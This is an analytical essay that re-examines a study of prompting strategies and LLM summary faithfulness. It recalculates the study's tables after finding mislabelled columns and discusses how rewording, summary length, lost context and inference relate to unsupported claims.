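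Yuan and Zhang's text supports this reading. They write that AlignScores on the scientific tables approach 98% to 100% for every method. Under the printed SciGen label, the scores start at 76.5. With the eight rows in alphabetical order, the scores under that label run from 95.9 to 99.5 (recalculated).

The two doctoral students' ratings of how-to articles are consistent with the rest of the evidence. Across the five systems the students rated, the correlation between their faithfulness ratings and AlignScore is −0.49 with the printed labels and 0.84 with the alphabetical ones (recalculated). Five systems would be weak evidence on their own.

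Each system's headline average covers all eight datasets, so the order of the scores does not affect it, but the order does change the results for particular kinds of document. In the published averages for long documents, for example, self-consistency scores 79.3 on AlignScore and chain of thought scores 38.1. With the corrected labels, self-consistency falls to 37.7 (recalculated).

The advice on which method to use for each dataset also changes. The table below repeats Yuan and Zhang's calculation with the corrected labels, averaging each system's ranks on SummaC and AlignScore.

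| Documents | Most faithful, as published | Most faithful, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| News stories | GPT-5 | Plain prompt |
| Chats | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| Reddit posts | Plain prompt | Cited |
| How-to articles | Extract-then-abstract | GPT-5 |
| Scientific papers | Cited | GPT-5 and o3 (tied) |
| Groups of news articles | GPT-5 | o1 |
| Novels | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| Scientific tables | GPT-5 | Chain of thought |

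The correction also weakens the case that pointing to sentences in the source protects faithfulness. Two strategies include this step, and only one of them, cited summarization, still leads on any dataset. Chain of thought, which does not include it, leads on another.

### The scientific papers

With the corrected labels, the strangest scores in the study are those for the scientific papers. The table below compares three measures of faithfulness on these papers for the five systems that the students rated. The automatic scores use the corrected labels.

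| System | AlignScore | SummaC | Students' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 83.5 | 45.5 | 4.15 |
| Self-consistency | 6.4 | 40.4 | 4.20 |
| Decomposition | 66.1 | 43.7 | 4.20 |
| Extract-then-abstract | 12.1 | 45.7 | 3.70 |
| GPT-5 | 91.6 | 48.6 | 4.50 |

Self-consistency's summaries had an AlignScore of 6.4, which would mean that the sources support almost nothing in them. But the students rated them slightly above the plain prompt's summaries, and the two sets' SummaC scores differ by only five points.

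The score is harder still to accept because self-consistency only picks one of three plain-prompt summaries. AlignScore can't exceed 100, so even if the judge had picked the worst candidate every time and the other two were always perfect, the three candidates could average at most

$$\frac{6.4 + 100 + 100}{3} = 68.8$$

The plain prompt scored 83.5 when it wrote a single summary at temperature 0. For that score to fall to 6.4, the higher temperature would have to make the prompt's summaries much less faithful, and a judge instructed to reward faithfulness would also have to choose very badly.

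The lengths of the summaries suggest another explanation. Iterative refinement also begins with a plain-prompt summary, and its final summaries are longer than the plain prompt's on the other seven datasets but 27% shorter on the scientific papers (recalculated). Self-consistency's summaries of these papers are 29% shorter, although each is a plain-prompt summary. The plain prompt's own summaries of the papers may therefore come from a different run or different settings. This is a guess, and it would not settle whether the high scores or the low ones are wrong.

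AlignScore may also be unreliable on documents as long as these papers. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six automatic faithfulness measures, including AlignScore and two versions of SummaC, on science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. They had GPT-4o edit summaries in seven ways that should leave them just as faithful, such as paraphrasing, replacing words with synonyms, and turning a statement into an equivalent negative one. A good measure would give each edited summary about the same score as the original.

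To score a summary sentence, Mujahid and colleagues retrieved the source sentences most similar to it, added the text around each, and kept the highest score from any of these passages. Scores on all six measures shifted even when only the wording had changed. AlignScore's scores fell sharply on court judgments after paraphrasing, negation or compression, but were steadier on the stories. Scores from the two SummaC versions changed moderately. The measures were also less reliable for claims that resembled many parts of the source, which are common in summaries that condense a lot of text.

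Sensitivity to prompt wording could explain some differences between prompts on long documents. It is a poor explanation for the gap between the plain prompt and self-consistency, because both sets of summaries came from the same prompt.

### The other seven datasets

Leaving out the scientific papers narrows the range of the twelve systems' AlignScore averages from 60.0–72.9 to 66.7–70.6 (recalculated). The plain prompt still has the highest average, just ahead of o1 and GPT-5. Its lead over the explicit strategies ranges from 1.1 points for cited summarization to 3.9 for question-answer guided summarization, and averages 2.6 points, down from 10.3.

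Excluding the papers changes the SummaC results much less. The plain prompt scores 0.3 to 4.6 points higher than the strategies with the papers included and 0.4 to 4.3 points higher without them (recalculated). Both measures then show a small loss, which is better evidence than a large loss on one and a small loss on the other.

The table below shows where the AlignScore loss occurs (all scores recalculated using the corrected labels).

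| Documents | Plain prompt | Range of the eight strategies | Strategies below the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 45.6 | 32.4 to 44.6 | 8 |
| How-to articles | 93.8 | 76.5 to 94.2 | 7 |
| Reddit posts | 56.3 | 49.9 to 60.2 | 6 |
| Groups of news articles | 40.7 | 33.6 to 44.3 | 5 |
| Novels | 72.4 | 67.0 to 73.2 | 5 |
| Scientific tables | 98.4 | 95.9 to 99.5 | 5 |
| Chats | 86.8 | 86.6 to 90.1 | 1 |
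| Scientific papers | 83.5 | 6.4 to 66.1 | 8 |

Outside the scientific papers, the plain prompt scores higher than the explicit strategies in 37 of 56 comparisons. The clearest losses are on how-to articles, where seven strategies trail it by 5 to 17 points. The students also rated the worst of these, decomposition, below the plain prompt, at 4.15 against 4.60. But on chats, seven of the eight strategies score higher than the plain prompt. Explicit prompting doesn't seem to lower faithfulness by a fixed amount across every kind of document.

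The headline correlation between BERTScore and AlignScore also depends on the papers. It is about −0.69 when both scores include the papers and about −0.28 when they are left out of AlignScore (recalculated). Among twelve unrelated pairs, a correlation at least as strong as −0.28 would arise by chance about 37% of the time. Leaving the papers out of BERTScore too gives −0.31, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 33% of the time.

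Dropping a dataset after seeing its results is usually bad practice, because it lets an analyst remove inconvenient results. The reasons for doing so here are the conflict with SummaC, the students' ratings and the design of self-consistency, not the direction of the result. They also don't depend on the corrected labels. With the labels as printed, self-consistency's collapse would occur entirely on news stories instead, and a single column would still account for most of its deficit.

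The remaining difference is small enough for chance to matter. Yuan and Zhang ran each system only once per document, and Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) warn against relying on a single summary in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*. They had a Llama model summarize one news story 100 times with the same prompt and settings, and the BERTScores ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. That scale evidently differs from the one in Yuan and Zhang's tables, but the spread is still wide.

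Bhatnagar and colleagues propose a stability coefficient that captures this variation. If a document's *k* summaries have scores *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>k</sub>, the coefficient is

$$\epsilon = 1 - \max_{i<j}|x_i - x_j|$$

The coefficient for the news story would be 0.70. It is deliberately pessimistic, since the two most extreme summaries determine it, and a model's overall stability is its lowest coefficient across documents. The study tested three models on three genres, with more than 28,000 summaries, and found statistically significant differences in how much the models varied.

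Averaging over many documents removes much of this noise. If one summary's AlignScore varied between runs with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard deviation would be about 1.1 points for the average over 700 documents and about 1.6 for the difference between two systems. The smallest leads in the recalculated averages could easily be due to chance, but a lead of nearly four points probably isn't. Most of Yuan and Zhang's GPT-4.1 runs used temperature 0, which should reduce the variation, while Bhatnagar and colleagues used the models' default settings.

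### Adding two worked examples

If explicit steps make GPT-4.1 less faithful, they should still do so when the prompt also contains two examples of good summaries. The table below gives the two-shot averages.

| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | SummaC | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 21.6 | 85.0 | 35.3 | 57.6 |
| Chain of thought | 21.4 | 85.6 | 33.0 | 60.9 |
| Extract-then-abstract | 20.9 | 85.9 | 33.1 | 59.5 |
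| Question-answer guided | 19.9 | 85.4 | 32.0 | 62.7 |
| Cited | 20.2 | 84.3 | 32.1 | 59.7 |
| Decomposition | 18.5 | 83.9 | 30.4 | 62.0 |
| Plan-then-write | 18.0 | 85.3 | 29.9 | 60.6 |
| Iterative refinement | 21.6 | 86.3 | 31.1 | 59.5 |
| Self-consistency | 21.0 | 85.9 | 31.4 | 58.2 |

The plain prompt ranks last on AlignScore but first on SummaC, so the choice of measures can reverse the conclusion. Six of the eight strategies beat the plain prompt on both BERTScore and AlignScore, the pair behind the headline correlation. That would mean that explicit steps improve quality and faithfulness together. But the plain prompt beats all eight strategies on both ROUGE and SummaC, though its ROUGE lead over iterative refinement is only 0.05 points.

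Even with the scientific papers excluded, the plain prompt no longer leads in the two-shot results. It trails the eight strategies by 3.3 to 6.4 AlignScore points (recalculated), a larger gap than its zero-shot lead. Excluding the papers also changes the two-shot correlation between BERTScore and AlignScore from −0.58 to 0.34 (recalculated).

About nine tenths of the plain prompt's fall in AlignScore comes from three datasets (recalculated). Its score drops from 83.5 to 26.1 on the scientific papers, from 56.3 to 29.4 on Reddit posts, and from 40.7 to 18.9 on groups of news articles. None of these large drops appears in the SummaC scores, and on the Reddit posts SummaC rises from 25.2 to 32.2. Two measures of the same property shouldn't move so far in opposite directions on the same summaries, and without human ratings of the two-shot summaries there is no good way to choose between them.

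Yuan and Zhang write that adding examples makes explicit methods such as self-consistency and iterative refinement less faithful, while reasoning models stay the same or improve slightly. On AlignScore, however, self-consistency loses 1.8 points and iterative refinement loses 0.6, while the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 lose 6.2 and 2.8. The plain prompt, which Yuan and Zhang leave out of their comparison, loses 14.6.

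Copying errors add to the doubt. Chain of thought has identical faithfulness scores in the zero-shot and two-shot settings, but its average ROUGE rises from 17.5 to 21.4, so the summaries must have changed. On three datasets (chats, Reddit posts and how-to articles), o1's two-shot SummaC and AlignScore values also exactly match chain of thought's. At least one of chain of thought's two rows is therefore probably wrong, and its true zero-shot faithfulness is uncertain.

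### Ratings by people and by a model judge

Human ratings avoid the weaknesses of automatic measures, but the two doctoral students rated only five of the twelve systems, and only on how-to articles, scientific papers and scientific tables. The model judge rated all twelve on all eight datasets. Each cell below gives the students' average and then the judge's, both out of 5.

| System | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
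|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.22, 4.97 | 3.82, 4.93 | 4.03, 4.57 |
| Self-consistency | 4.27, 4.99 | 3.72, 4.93 | 4.20, 4.69 |
| Decomposition | 4.22, 4.98 | 3.83, 4.95 | 3.77, 4.07 |
| Extract-then-abstract | 3.98, 4.99 | 2.77, 4.68 | 4.42, 4.85 |
| GPT-5 | 4.42, 4.96 | 4.48, 4.83 | 3.17, 4.40 |

The students found no general loss of faithfulness from explicit prompts. Self-consistency scored slightly higher than the plain prompt. Decomposition matched the plain prompt overall, scoring higher on tables and lower on how-to articles. Only extract-then-abstract scored lower overall, by 0.24.

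That one strategy doesn't fit the idea of a trade very well either. Its BERTScore was 0.9 points above the plain prompt's, so it improved quality as measured by similarity to the reference summaries. But the students rated its summaries much less complete, averaging 2.77 against 3.82. For a reader who wanted the main content of the source, its summaries were less complete and less faithful, and their only advantage was brevity.

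These ratings can't detect small differences. All 45 of the students' dataset averages are multiples of 0.05, which suggests that each average comes from about 20 whole-number marks, or about 60 marks per system. If individual marks had a standard deviation of 0.7, the difference between two systems would have a standard error of about 0.13, or more if the two students' marks for the same summary tended to agree. The gap of 0.05 between self-consistency and the plain prompt is too small to be meaningful at that precision, and the extract-then-abstract gap is borderline. The ratings could therefore miss a loss as small as the one that remains in the automatic scores.

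The model judge's faithfulness scores don't help answer this question because they barely vary. Its averages range from 4.96 to 4.99 in Yuan and Zhang's comparison with the students, and from 4.95 to 4.99 across all twelve systems. If it gave only whole-number scores, it marked down at most five summaries in every hundred. Under the rubric, a 5 means no errors and a 4 means small imprecisions, so the students' averages near 4.2 suggest that they found minor faults much more often than the model judge did.

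The judge recorded only tiny differences in faithfulness, and they conflict with the other measurements. It rated extract-then-abstract above GPT-5, while the students ranked GPT-5 first and extract-then-abstract last. It also scored all eight explicit strategies equal to or above the plain prompt, by at most 0.02, which contradicts AlignScore and SummaC.

The same judge was more useful on conciseness, where it ranked the five systems in almost the same order as the students did. Some of its completeness scores are odd. Question-answer guided summarization received 1.93 on groups of news articles, although its summaries there were the longest and had the highest ROUGE score. A score that low looks like another processing fault, though long summaries can still miss key points.

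Agreement between model judges and people varies widely across models and datasets. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compares judges with human labels on the benchmark Laban and colleagues assembled for SummaC. A Llama 3.1 judge reached a balanced accuracy of 59.1% in a single run and 61.4% with voting across three runs, well below the 74.4% of SummaC-Conv, a much smaller system. Newer and larger judges generally did better.

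Asking a judge about one sentence at a time may also help. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), models judged each sentence of a summary separately, and an annotator who couldn't see their answers labeled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, while Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%. Even a 10% error rate is a problem when comparing good summarizers. If only about 5% of a summarizer's sentences are unsupported, the judge makes more mistakes than the summarizer, and those mistakes can hide small differences between prompts.

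Asking model judges to compare summaries can also reveal differences. Liu and colleagues had five recent models score human and model summaries on each quality and rank them overall. Like human raters, the models consistently favored the human summaries on faithfulness and informativeness, even though the alternatives included summaries they had written. Model judges can therefore detect differences in faithfulness, and near-perfect scores for almost every summary reflect a judge's particular setup.

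### Errors in the reference summaries

Similarity to a reference summary is also a flawed measure of quality in this supposed trade-off, because a system may score lower simply for leaving out claims in the reference that the source text doesn't support.

The best-known example is XSum, a dataset of news stories with one-sentence summaries. Maynez and colleagues found in 2020 that more than 70% of its references contained factual inconsistencies, according to *PrefixNLI* (2025). *PrefixNLI* introduces a method that steers a model away from unsupported text during generation. The method lowered ROUGE-L on XSum, and the paper attributes the drop to the references. In one case, the source reports on a rowing race that Romania won, but the reference describes an assault on two men in Northern Ireland, so no faithful summary could score well against that reference.

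XSum is an extreme case and isn't among Yuan and Zhang's eight datasets, but the problem isn't limited to XSum. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites two 2023 studies in which people often rated the references in established datasets poorly, including on consistency with the source. Even openly available models did better in those studies.

Yuan and Zhang's worked example contains such an error. The source, a how-to article on cutting vegetables into thin sticks, recommends pieces 2 to 3 inches long for cooking and allows longer ones for eating raw. The summary written by decomposition gave 2 to 3 inches as the length for all pieces, which Yuan and Zhang marked as a hallucination. The human reference makes the same mistake: it tells readers to cut chunks 2 to 3 inches long and doesn't mention raw vegetables. On that detail, a summary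 gets a higher ROUGE score for repeating the mistake than for keeping the condition.

However, human summaries aren't always less faithful than model summaries. When Liu and colleagues used models as judges, human summaries beat those of each of the five models between 70% and 95% of the time. The quality of reference summaries depends heavily on how people produced them. Someone who writes a summary with the source at hand is likely to be more accurate than a dataset builder who uses an existing sentence from a web page as the summary.

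Faulty references also can't explain much of the difference between prompts. GPT-4.1 never saw the references when it wrote zero-shot summaries, so an elaborate prompt could not have led it to invent the same unsupported claims unless it had memorized them in training. Otherwise, it could match only predictable faults, such as a dropped condition. Faithful summaries still had supported wording left to match, because ROUGE averages were below 20 out of 100, far from any ceiling that the unsupported parts of the references would impose.

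## Do rewording, added detail and lost context cause the unsupported claims?

Rewording, added detail and lost context can each introduce unsupported claims into a summary, but none of them explains why all eight of Yuan and Zhang's explicit strategies score slightly below the plain prompt on faithfulness. Rewording could explain the lower scores of two strategies, and length could explain several, though with clear exceptions. Lost context could apply only to the one strategy in which the model writes the final summary without seeing the source.

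### Rewording in older summarizers

A summary sentence copied from the source is very likely to be faithful, while rewording leaves room for mistakes. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, measured the difference in five summarizers that predate today's large language models. They excluded sentences that copied a source sentence or a continuous part of one, and annotators judged 200 of the remaining sentences from each system. Two of the systems, PGC and BertSum, had separate versions trained on two news datasets: CNN/Daily Mail, whose reference summaries reuse much of the source's wording, and XSum, whose references reuse little.

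| System | Training data | Three-word runs not in the source | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGC | CNN and Daily Mail | 13% | 70% |
| PGC | XSum | 97% | 40% |
| BertSum | CNN and Daily Mail | 39% | 95% |
| BertSum | XSum | 98% | 61% |

BertSum and PGC were both much less faithful when they copied less. But on CNN and Daily Mail stories, BertSum reworded three times as much as PGC and was still far more faithful, so faithfulness depends on the model as well as the amount of copying. XSum's references also contain many unsupported claims, and systems trained on them may have learned to invent content as well as reword the source.

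A summary can also make a false claim using only words copied from the source. One system summarized a story about the death of the world's oldest person and gave her date of birth, 5 March 1898, as her date of death. Every word of its sentence came from the story, but the system had joined pieces of two sentences that didn't belong together.

In *Evaluating the tradeoff between abstractiveness and factuality in abstractive summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of rewording directly by constraining the model as it wrote. As rewording increased, human ratings of factuality generally fell. This is better evidence that rewording itself reduces factuality, at least in models of that generation.

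### Comparing systems at equal copying

If copying improves faithfulness, a new method can look more faithful just because it copies more. To separate the effect of copying from other gains in faithfulness, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured coverage, the share of a summary's words that come from the source. They sorted their training examples into four groups by the coverage of the reference summaries and trained a separate copy of the language model BART on each group. None of the four models was trained specifically for faithfulness, so together they give a curve showing how much extra copying improves it.

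If a system has coverage *x* and faithfulness *f*, and the curve's height at that coverage is *c*(*x*), the system's effective faithfulness is

$$f - c(x)$$

The table applies this to Gigaword, a dataset in which the model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news story. The first four rows define the curve. The last two columns are recalculated from straight lines between those four points.

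| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Effective faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with least copying | 50.3 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 0 |
| Second group | 60.6 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 0 |
| Third group | 73.6 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 0 |
| Group with most copying | 86.9 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 0 |
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
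| DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Loss truncation removes the training examples that the model reproduces least accurately, and DAE trains only on words that an automatic check marks as supported. Both were three to four points more faithful than ordinary BART, but they also copied more, and neither reached the curve. Ladhak and colleagues' own selector takes the four groups' headlines for each story and picks the least copied one that a trained checker classifies as faithful. It copied much less than ordinary BART and was slightly more faithful.

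When human judgments replaced the checker, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful, and their coverage was only 63.6%. Nearly every story therefore had at least one faithful headline among its four, often a heavily reworded one. These models can reword heavily without making errors, although rewording makes errors more likely.

The curve may overstate how much rewording reduces faithfulness. A reference headline that shares few words with its story is also more likely to contain information that isn't in the story, so training on the low-copying groups may have led BART to add content.

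### Rewording in the eight strategies

Yuan and Zhang report that more abstractive summaries have lower SummaC and ROUGE scores. The table gives their averages for abstractiveness and length over all eight datasets. The last two columns show each system's difference from the plain prompt, recalculated without the scientific papers because the AlignScores for those papers are doubtful.

| System | Abstractiveness | Length as share of source | SummaC difference | AlignScore difference |
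|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 61.3% | 28.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 65.7% | 37.9% | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Extract-then-abstract | 61.5% | 23.5% | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Question-answer guided | 61.3% | 41.6% | −1.6 | −3.9 |
| Cited | 63.4% | 26.2% | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Decomposition | 66.7% | 35.1% | −3.7 | −2.9 |
| Plan-then-write | 67.2% | 40.4% | −4.3 | −3.2 |
| Iterative refinement | 60.0% | 31.8% | −2.2 | −2.8 |
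| Self-consistency | 61.8% | 26.1% | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 59.5% | 36.2% | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Plan-then-write and decomposition fit the rewording explanation well, since they reword the most and lose the most on SummaC. Iterative refinement does not, because it rewords slightly less than the plain prompt and still loses two to three points on both measures. Self-consistency rewords about as much as the plain prompt and also loses about three points. Question-answer guided summarization has the largest AlignScore loss, though it rewords no more than the plain prompt.

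At most, then, rewording explains why two strategies score somewhat lower than the others on SummaC. Across the nine GPT-4.1 systems, abstractiveness has a correlation of about −0.5 with SummaC and −0.2 with AlignScore (recalculated, without the scientific papers). With only nine systems, either correlation could be due to chance. Even the correlation with SummaC does not necessarily mean that more abstractive summaries contain more errors, because automatic measures can give a low score to a faithful paraphrase.

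Yuan and Zhang based their claim on averages for five groups of systems, which hide these exceptions. The group containing iterative refinement and self-consistency is the least abstractive, but its average SummaC score (31.3) is lower than that of the group containing chain of thought and cited summarization (33.1; both averages recalculated).

### Packing in more detail

A prompt that asks for more detail could also cause errors, because every added name or number is one more thing to get wrong. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) designed a prompt called Chain of Density that adds detail while keeping length nearly constant. GPT-4 writes five summaries of a news story in a single response. The first is about 80 words long and deliberately vague, with plenty of filler. For each later version, GPT-4 picks one to three entities (such as people, places or organizations)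 from the story that the previous summary left out, and rewrites the summary at the same length to include them. It may not drop earlier entities, so it has to make room by cutting filler, compressing phrases and fusing sentences.

Fusing sentences is the risky part of rewording. Suppose a rewrite of the Harwick story reads, "Harwick will close the Mill Lane bridge after engineers found cracks on Tuesday." Every detail comes from the source, but Tuesday is when the council voted, not when the engineers found the cracks. The prompt requires each new entity to appear in the article, which guards against invented entities but not against wrong connections between real ones.

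Adams and colleagues ran the prompt on 100 CNN and Daily Mail stories. For every story, four of the researchers each picked the best of the five versions, and GPT-4 scored each version from 1 to 5.

| Version | Tokens | Entities | First-place votes | Coherence (GPT-4) | Faithfulness (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 6.4 | 8.3% | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 67 | 8.7 | 30.8% | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 67 | 9.9 | 23.0% | 4.84 | 5.00 |
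| 4 | 69 | 10.8 | 22.5% | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 72 | 12.1 | 15.5% | 4.61 | 4.97 |

The second version won the most votes, but 61% of the votes went to the third or later versions. Adams and colleagues infer that the judges preferred about 0.15 entities per token, close to the 0.151 in human summaries and above the 0.122 that GPT-4 produced with a plain prompt. The four judges agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the 0.15 figure is a rough average of differing tastes.

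The study found a conflict between detail and readability, since coherence fell steadily as entities were added. It found no such conflict between detail and faithfulness, but it could easily have missed one, because no person checked the summaries for unsupported claims and GPT-4's faithfulness scores barely changed while the number of entities nearly doubled. Yuan and Zhang's model judge also gave nearly uniform scores to summaries that people could tell apart.

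### Longer summaries

Longer summaries have more chances to contain at least one error, and errors may also make up a larger share of the text. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) divides summaries into segments and scores each one for faithfulness. The last segments tended to be the least faithful, and the decline was steeper in longer summaries. For short summaries, the decline was about the same whether the source had 1,000 tokens or 8,000, which suggests that it depends on the length of the output rather than the input. The models included Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both small, and Mistral did not show the pattern consistently in short summaries.

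In Yuan and Zhang's results, summary length tracks lower faithfulness scores slightly better than rewording does. Across the nine GPT-4.1 systems, length correlates at about −0.6 with AlignScore and −0.4 with SummaC (recalculated, without the scientific papers). The two methods with the longest summaries, question-answer guided summarization and plan-then-write, also have the largest AlignScore losses.

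Self-consistency and GPT-5 are the exceptions. Self-consistency's summaries are shorter than the plain prompt's on all eight datasets, yet it loses about three points on each measure. GPT-5's summaries are longer on all eight, yet it loses almost nothing. GPT-5 is a different model, so it may make fewer errors per sentence, but self-consistency uses the plain prompt on the same model.

Length also doesn't predict losses within a dataset. On chats, plan-then-write's summaries are 92% as long as the source on average, compared with 64% for the plain prompt, but its AlignScore is about a point higher (87.7 versus 86.8, recalculated). The human ratings contradict the length explanation too. Of the five systems that the two doctoral students rated, extract-then-abstract wrote the shortest summaries and had the lowest faithfulness rating, while GPT-5 wrote the longest and had the highest.

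Length may still explain the small losses in reasoning models. Jin and colleagues found that on English dialogues these models generally wrote longer summaries than their non-reasoning counterparts, so comparing the two does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of length.

### The vegetable-cutting example

Yuan and Zhang blame some errors on pipelines that split or filter the source. Their example is the how-to article on julienning (cutting vegetables into thin sticks). In the article, 2- to 3-inch pieces are recommended only for cooking, and the instructions are to stack the slices and cut them into sticks ⅛ to 1⁄16 of an inch thick.

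| Summary | Length rule | Stacking and final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Kept, with the condition | Kept |
| Self-consistency | Kept, with the condition | Kept |
| GPT-5 | Kept, with the condition | Kept |
| Decomposition | 2 to 3 inches for all sticks | Kept |
| Extract-then-abstract | Bite-sized, or longer if preferred | Missing |
| Human reference | 2 to 3 inches for all chunks | Kept, without the thickness |

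Yuan and Zhang attribute the missing condition to lost context, because decomposition summarizes the article in chunks. This is doubtful, since the source gives the condition and the length in the same sentence, and no division between sentences could have separated them. A more likely explanation is that the model summarized twice and so could have dropped the condition either when it summarized the chunk or when it merged the chunk summaries. The published example doesn't include the intermediate text, so it doesn't show which.

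Summaries written in a single pass, without chunking, also lose conditions. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, models most often broadened a conclusion by turning a statement about a specified number or share of people into one about people in general. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in model summaries as in summaries experts wrote for a medical journal's digest. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

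The decomposition summary contains other unsupported claims that Yuan and Zhang do not discuss. It says that uniform sticks "ensure even cooking and presentation" and that washing the knife, board and vegetables ensures hygiene. The article gives neither reason, though both are sensible. A model that merges short notes may add reasons to connect them, but one example isn't enough to show that.

In extract-then-abstract, the instruction probably matters more than any missing text. The second call includes the whole article, so the omitted step was available. But the prompt instructs the model to preserve facts supported by the extracted sentences and keep them consistent with the document. If the extraction missed the final cut, the prompt did little to make the model restore it.

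### When an omission becomes a false claim

Yuan and Zhang mark the missing step and the false length rule in the same color, but only the false rule is unfaithful. The extract-then-abstract summary is too incomplete for a reader to finish the job with it, though everything in it about cutting can still be true to the article.

The difference is a matter of logic. If a source states *A* and *B*, it also supports *A* alone. If it states that *L* holds under condition *C*, it doesn't support *L* alone:

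$$(A \land B) \Rightarrow A, \qquad \text{but} \qquad (C \rightarrow L) \not\Rightarrow L$$

Dropping a condition makes a claim broader than it was in the source, while leaving out a separate fact only makes the summary less complete. In the bridge story, a summary can safely omit the buses, but if it keeps "buses will run along Station Road" and drops "until then", a temporary change sounds permanent.

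Given this distinction, the students' low faithfulness rating for extract-then-abstract may partly reflect missing conditions, or the students may have penalized plain omissions under both completeness and faithfulness. Their rubric defines faithfulness as the absence of hallucination, distortion and factual error, and a missing step can seem like a distortion.

### Restoring the lost context

The best way to test whether lost context causes unsupported claims is to restore the context. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, did this for court cases and books of more than 100,000 tokens. In ordinary hierarchical merging, a model summarizes chunks of 8,000 tokens, then merges neighboring summaries repeatedly until one remains. The model receives the source text only in the first step. In one of their versions, the model also received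 key sentences from the source at every merge. In another, those sentences replaced the intermediate summaries.

They broke the Llama 3.1 70B summaries of one novel into separate claims and checked each claim against the book.

| Method | Correct | Contradicted by the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merging | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Merging with source sentences added | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
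| Merging with source sentences only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| Single pass, book cut to fit | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Adding source sentences reduced both kinds of error, as expected if lost context causes them, but the evidence is thin. The percentages would fit summaries of 22 claims each, and if so, the improvement is three claims. Across all 194 books, the added sentences raised AlignScore by only 0.7 points and lowered SummaC by 1.5.

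The version that used only source sentences did worst, even though its text came straight from the book. Ou and Lapata suggest that the extracted sentences don't fit together well and confuse the model. They also found that these summaries focused on minor details. Giving the model source text is therefore not enough if the connections between passages are unclear.

Lost context can explain only part of the faithfulness loss in Yuan and Zhang's strategies. If it explained all of it, decomposition should lose the most, because it is the only strategy whose final call lacks the document. But its AlignScore loss of 2.9 points is close to the average of 2.6 for all eight strategies. Its SummaC loss is large, but plan-then-write loses more even though it has the whole document.

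### Is inference beyond the source always a fault?

Some unsupported claims are reasonable guesses. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, examined errors in summaries of everyday conversations by GPT-4 and Alpaca, a smaller model. About 38% of the errors were what they call circumstantial inferences, which the conversation suggests but doesn't state, compared with only 1% of the errors by BART, an older model. In one chat, Greg and Betsy argue over who will pick up Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4 calls Johnny "their son". Rewording, added detail and lost context don't explain this guess, since the conversation is short and the model had all of it.

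People also draw conclusions when they summarize. Zeweniuk, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Beyond Paraphrasing*, matched individual facts in 45 human summaries to the source passages behind them and sorted the pairs into three types:

- In a *paraphrase*, the two passages entail each other.
- In a *generalization*, the summary describes the same event in broader terms, so the source entails the summary but not the reverse.
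- In a *conclusion*, the summary states something new that follows from the source.

For example, in one source, investigators are trying to piece together what led to two deaths. "Investigators are working on a case" is a generalization of this, and "Mystery surrounds the death of two brothers" is a conclusion drawn from it.

They also checked how many facts of each type in the human summaries had a match in summaries by two language models. The first three rows below show the makeup of the human summaries; the remaining facts matched no source passage. The last two rows show the share of each type that the models matched.

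| | Paraphrase | Generalization | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries, DUC news | 65.3% | 13.8% | 11.1% |
| Human summaries, Multi-News | 60.6% | 12.5% | 16.2% |
| Human summaries, business reviews | 55.8% | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| Matched by GPT-4o mini | 54.0% | 34.1% | 30.9% |
| Matched by Llama 3 8B | 55.6% | 35.5% | 33.1% |

Generalizations and conclusions make up 25% to 30% of the facts in the human summaries, and the models matched them much less often than they matched paraphrases. Multi-News is also one of Yuan and Zhang's datasets, so a system that never infers anything will miss part of what the Multi-News references contain. Prompts that encourage inference might therefore raise both reference similarity and the risk of unsupported claims. But Zeweniuk and colleagues caution that, although models seldom make the same inferences as people, the results can't show whether they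 make different ones.

By these definitions, the source entails every generalization and conclusion, so neither is unfaithful. The julienne error, "Cut the sticks 2 to 3 inches long", is not a generalization, because it is more definite than the article and does not follow from it. "Cut the sticks to a length that suits their use" would be a generalization, because it is vaguer than the article and follows from it.

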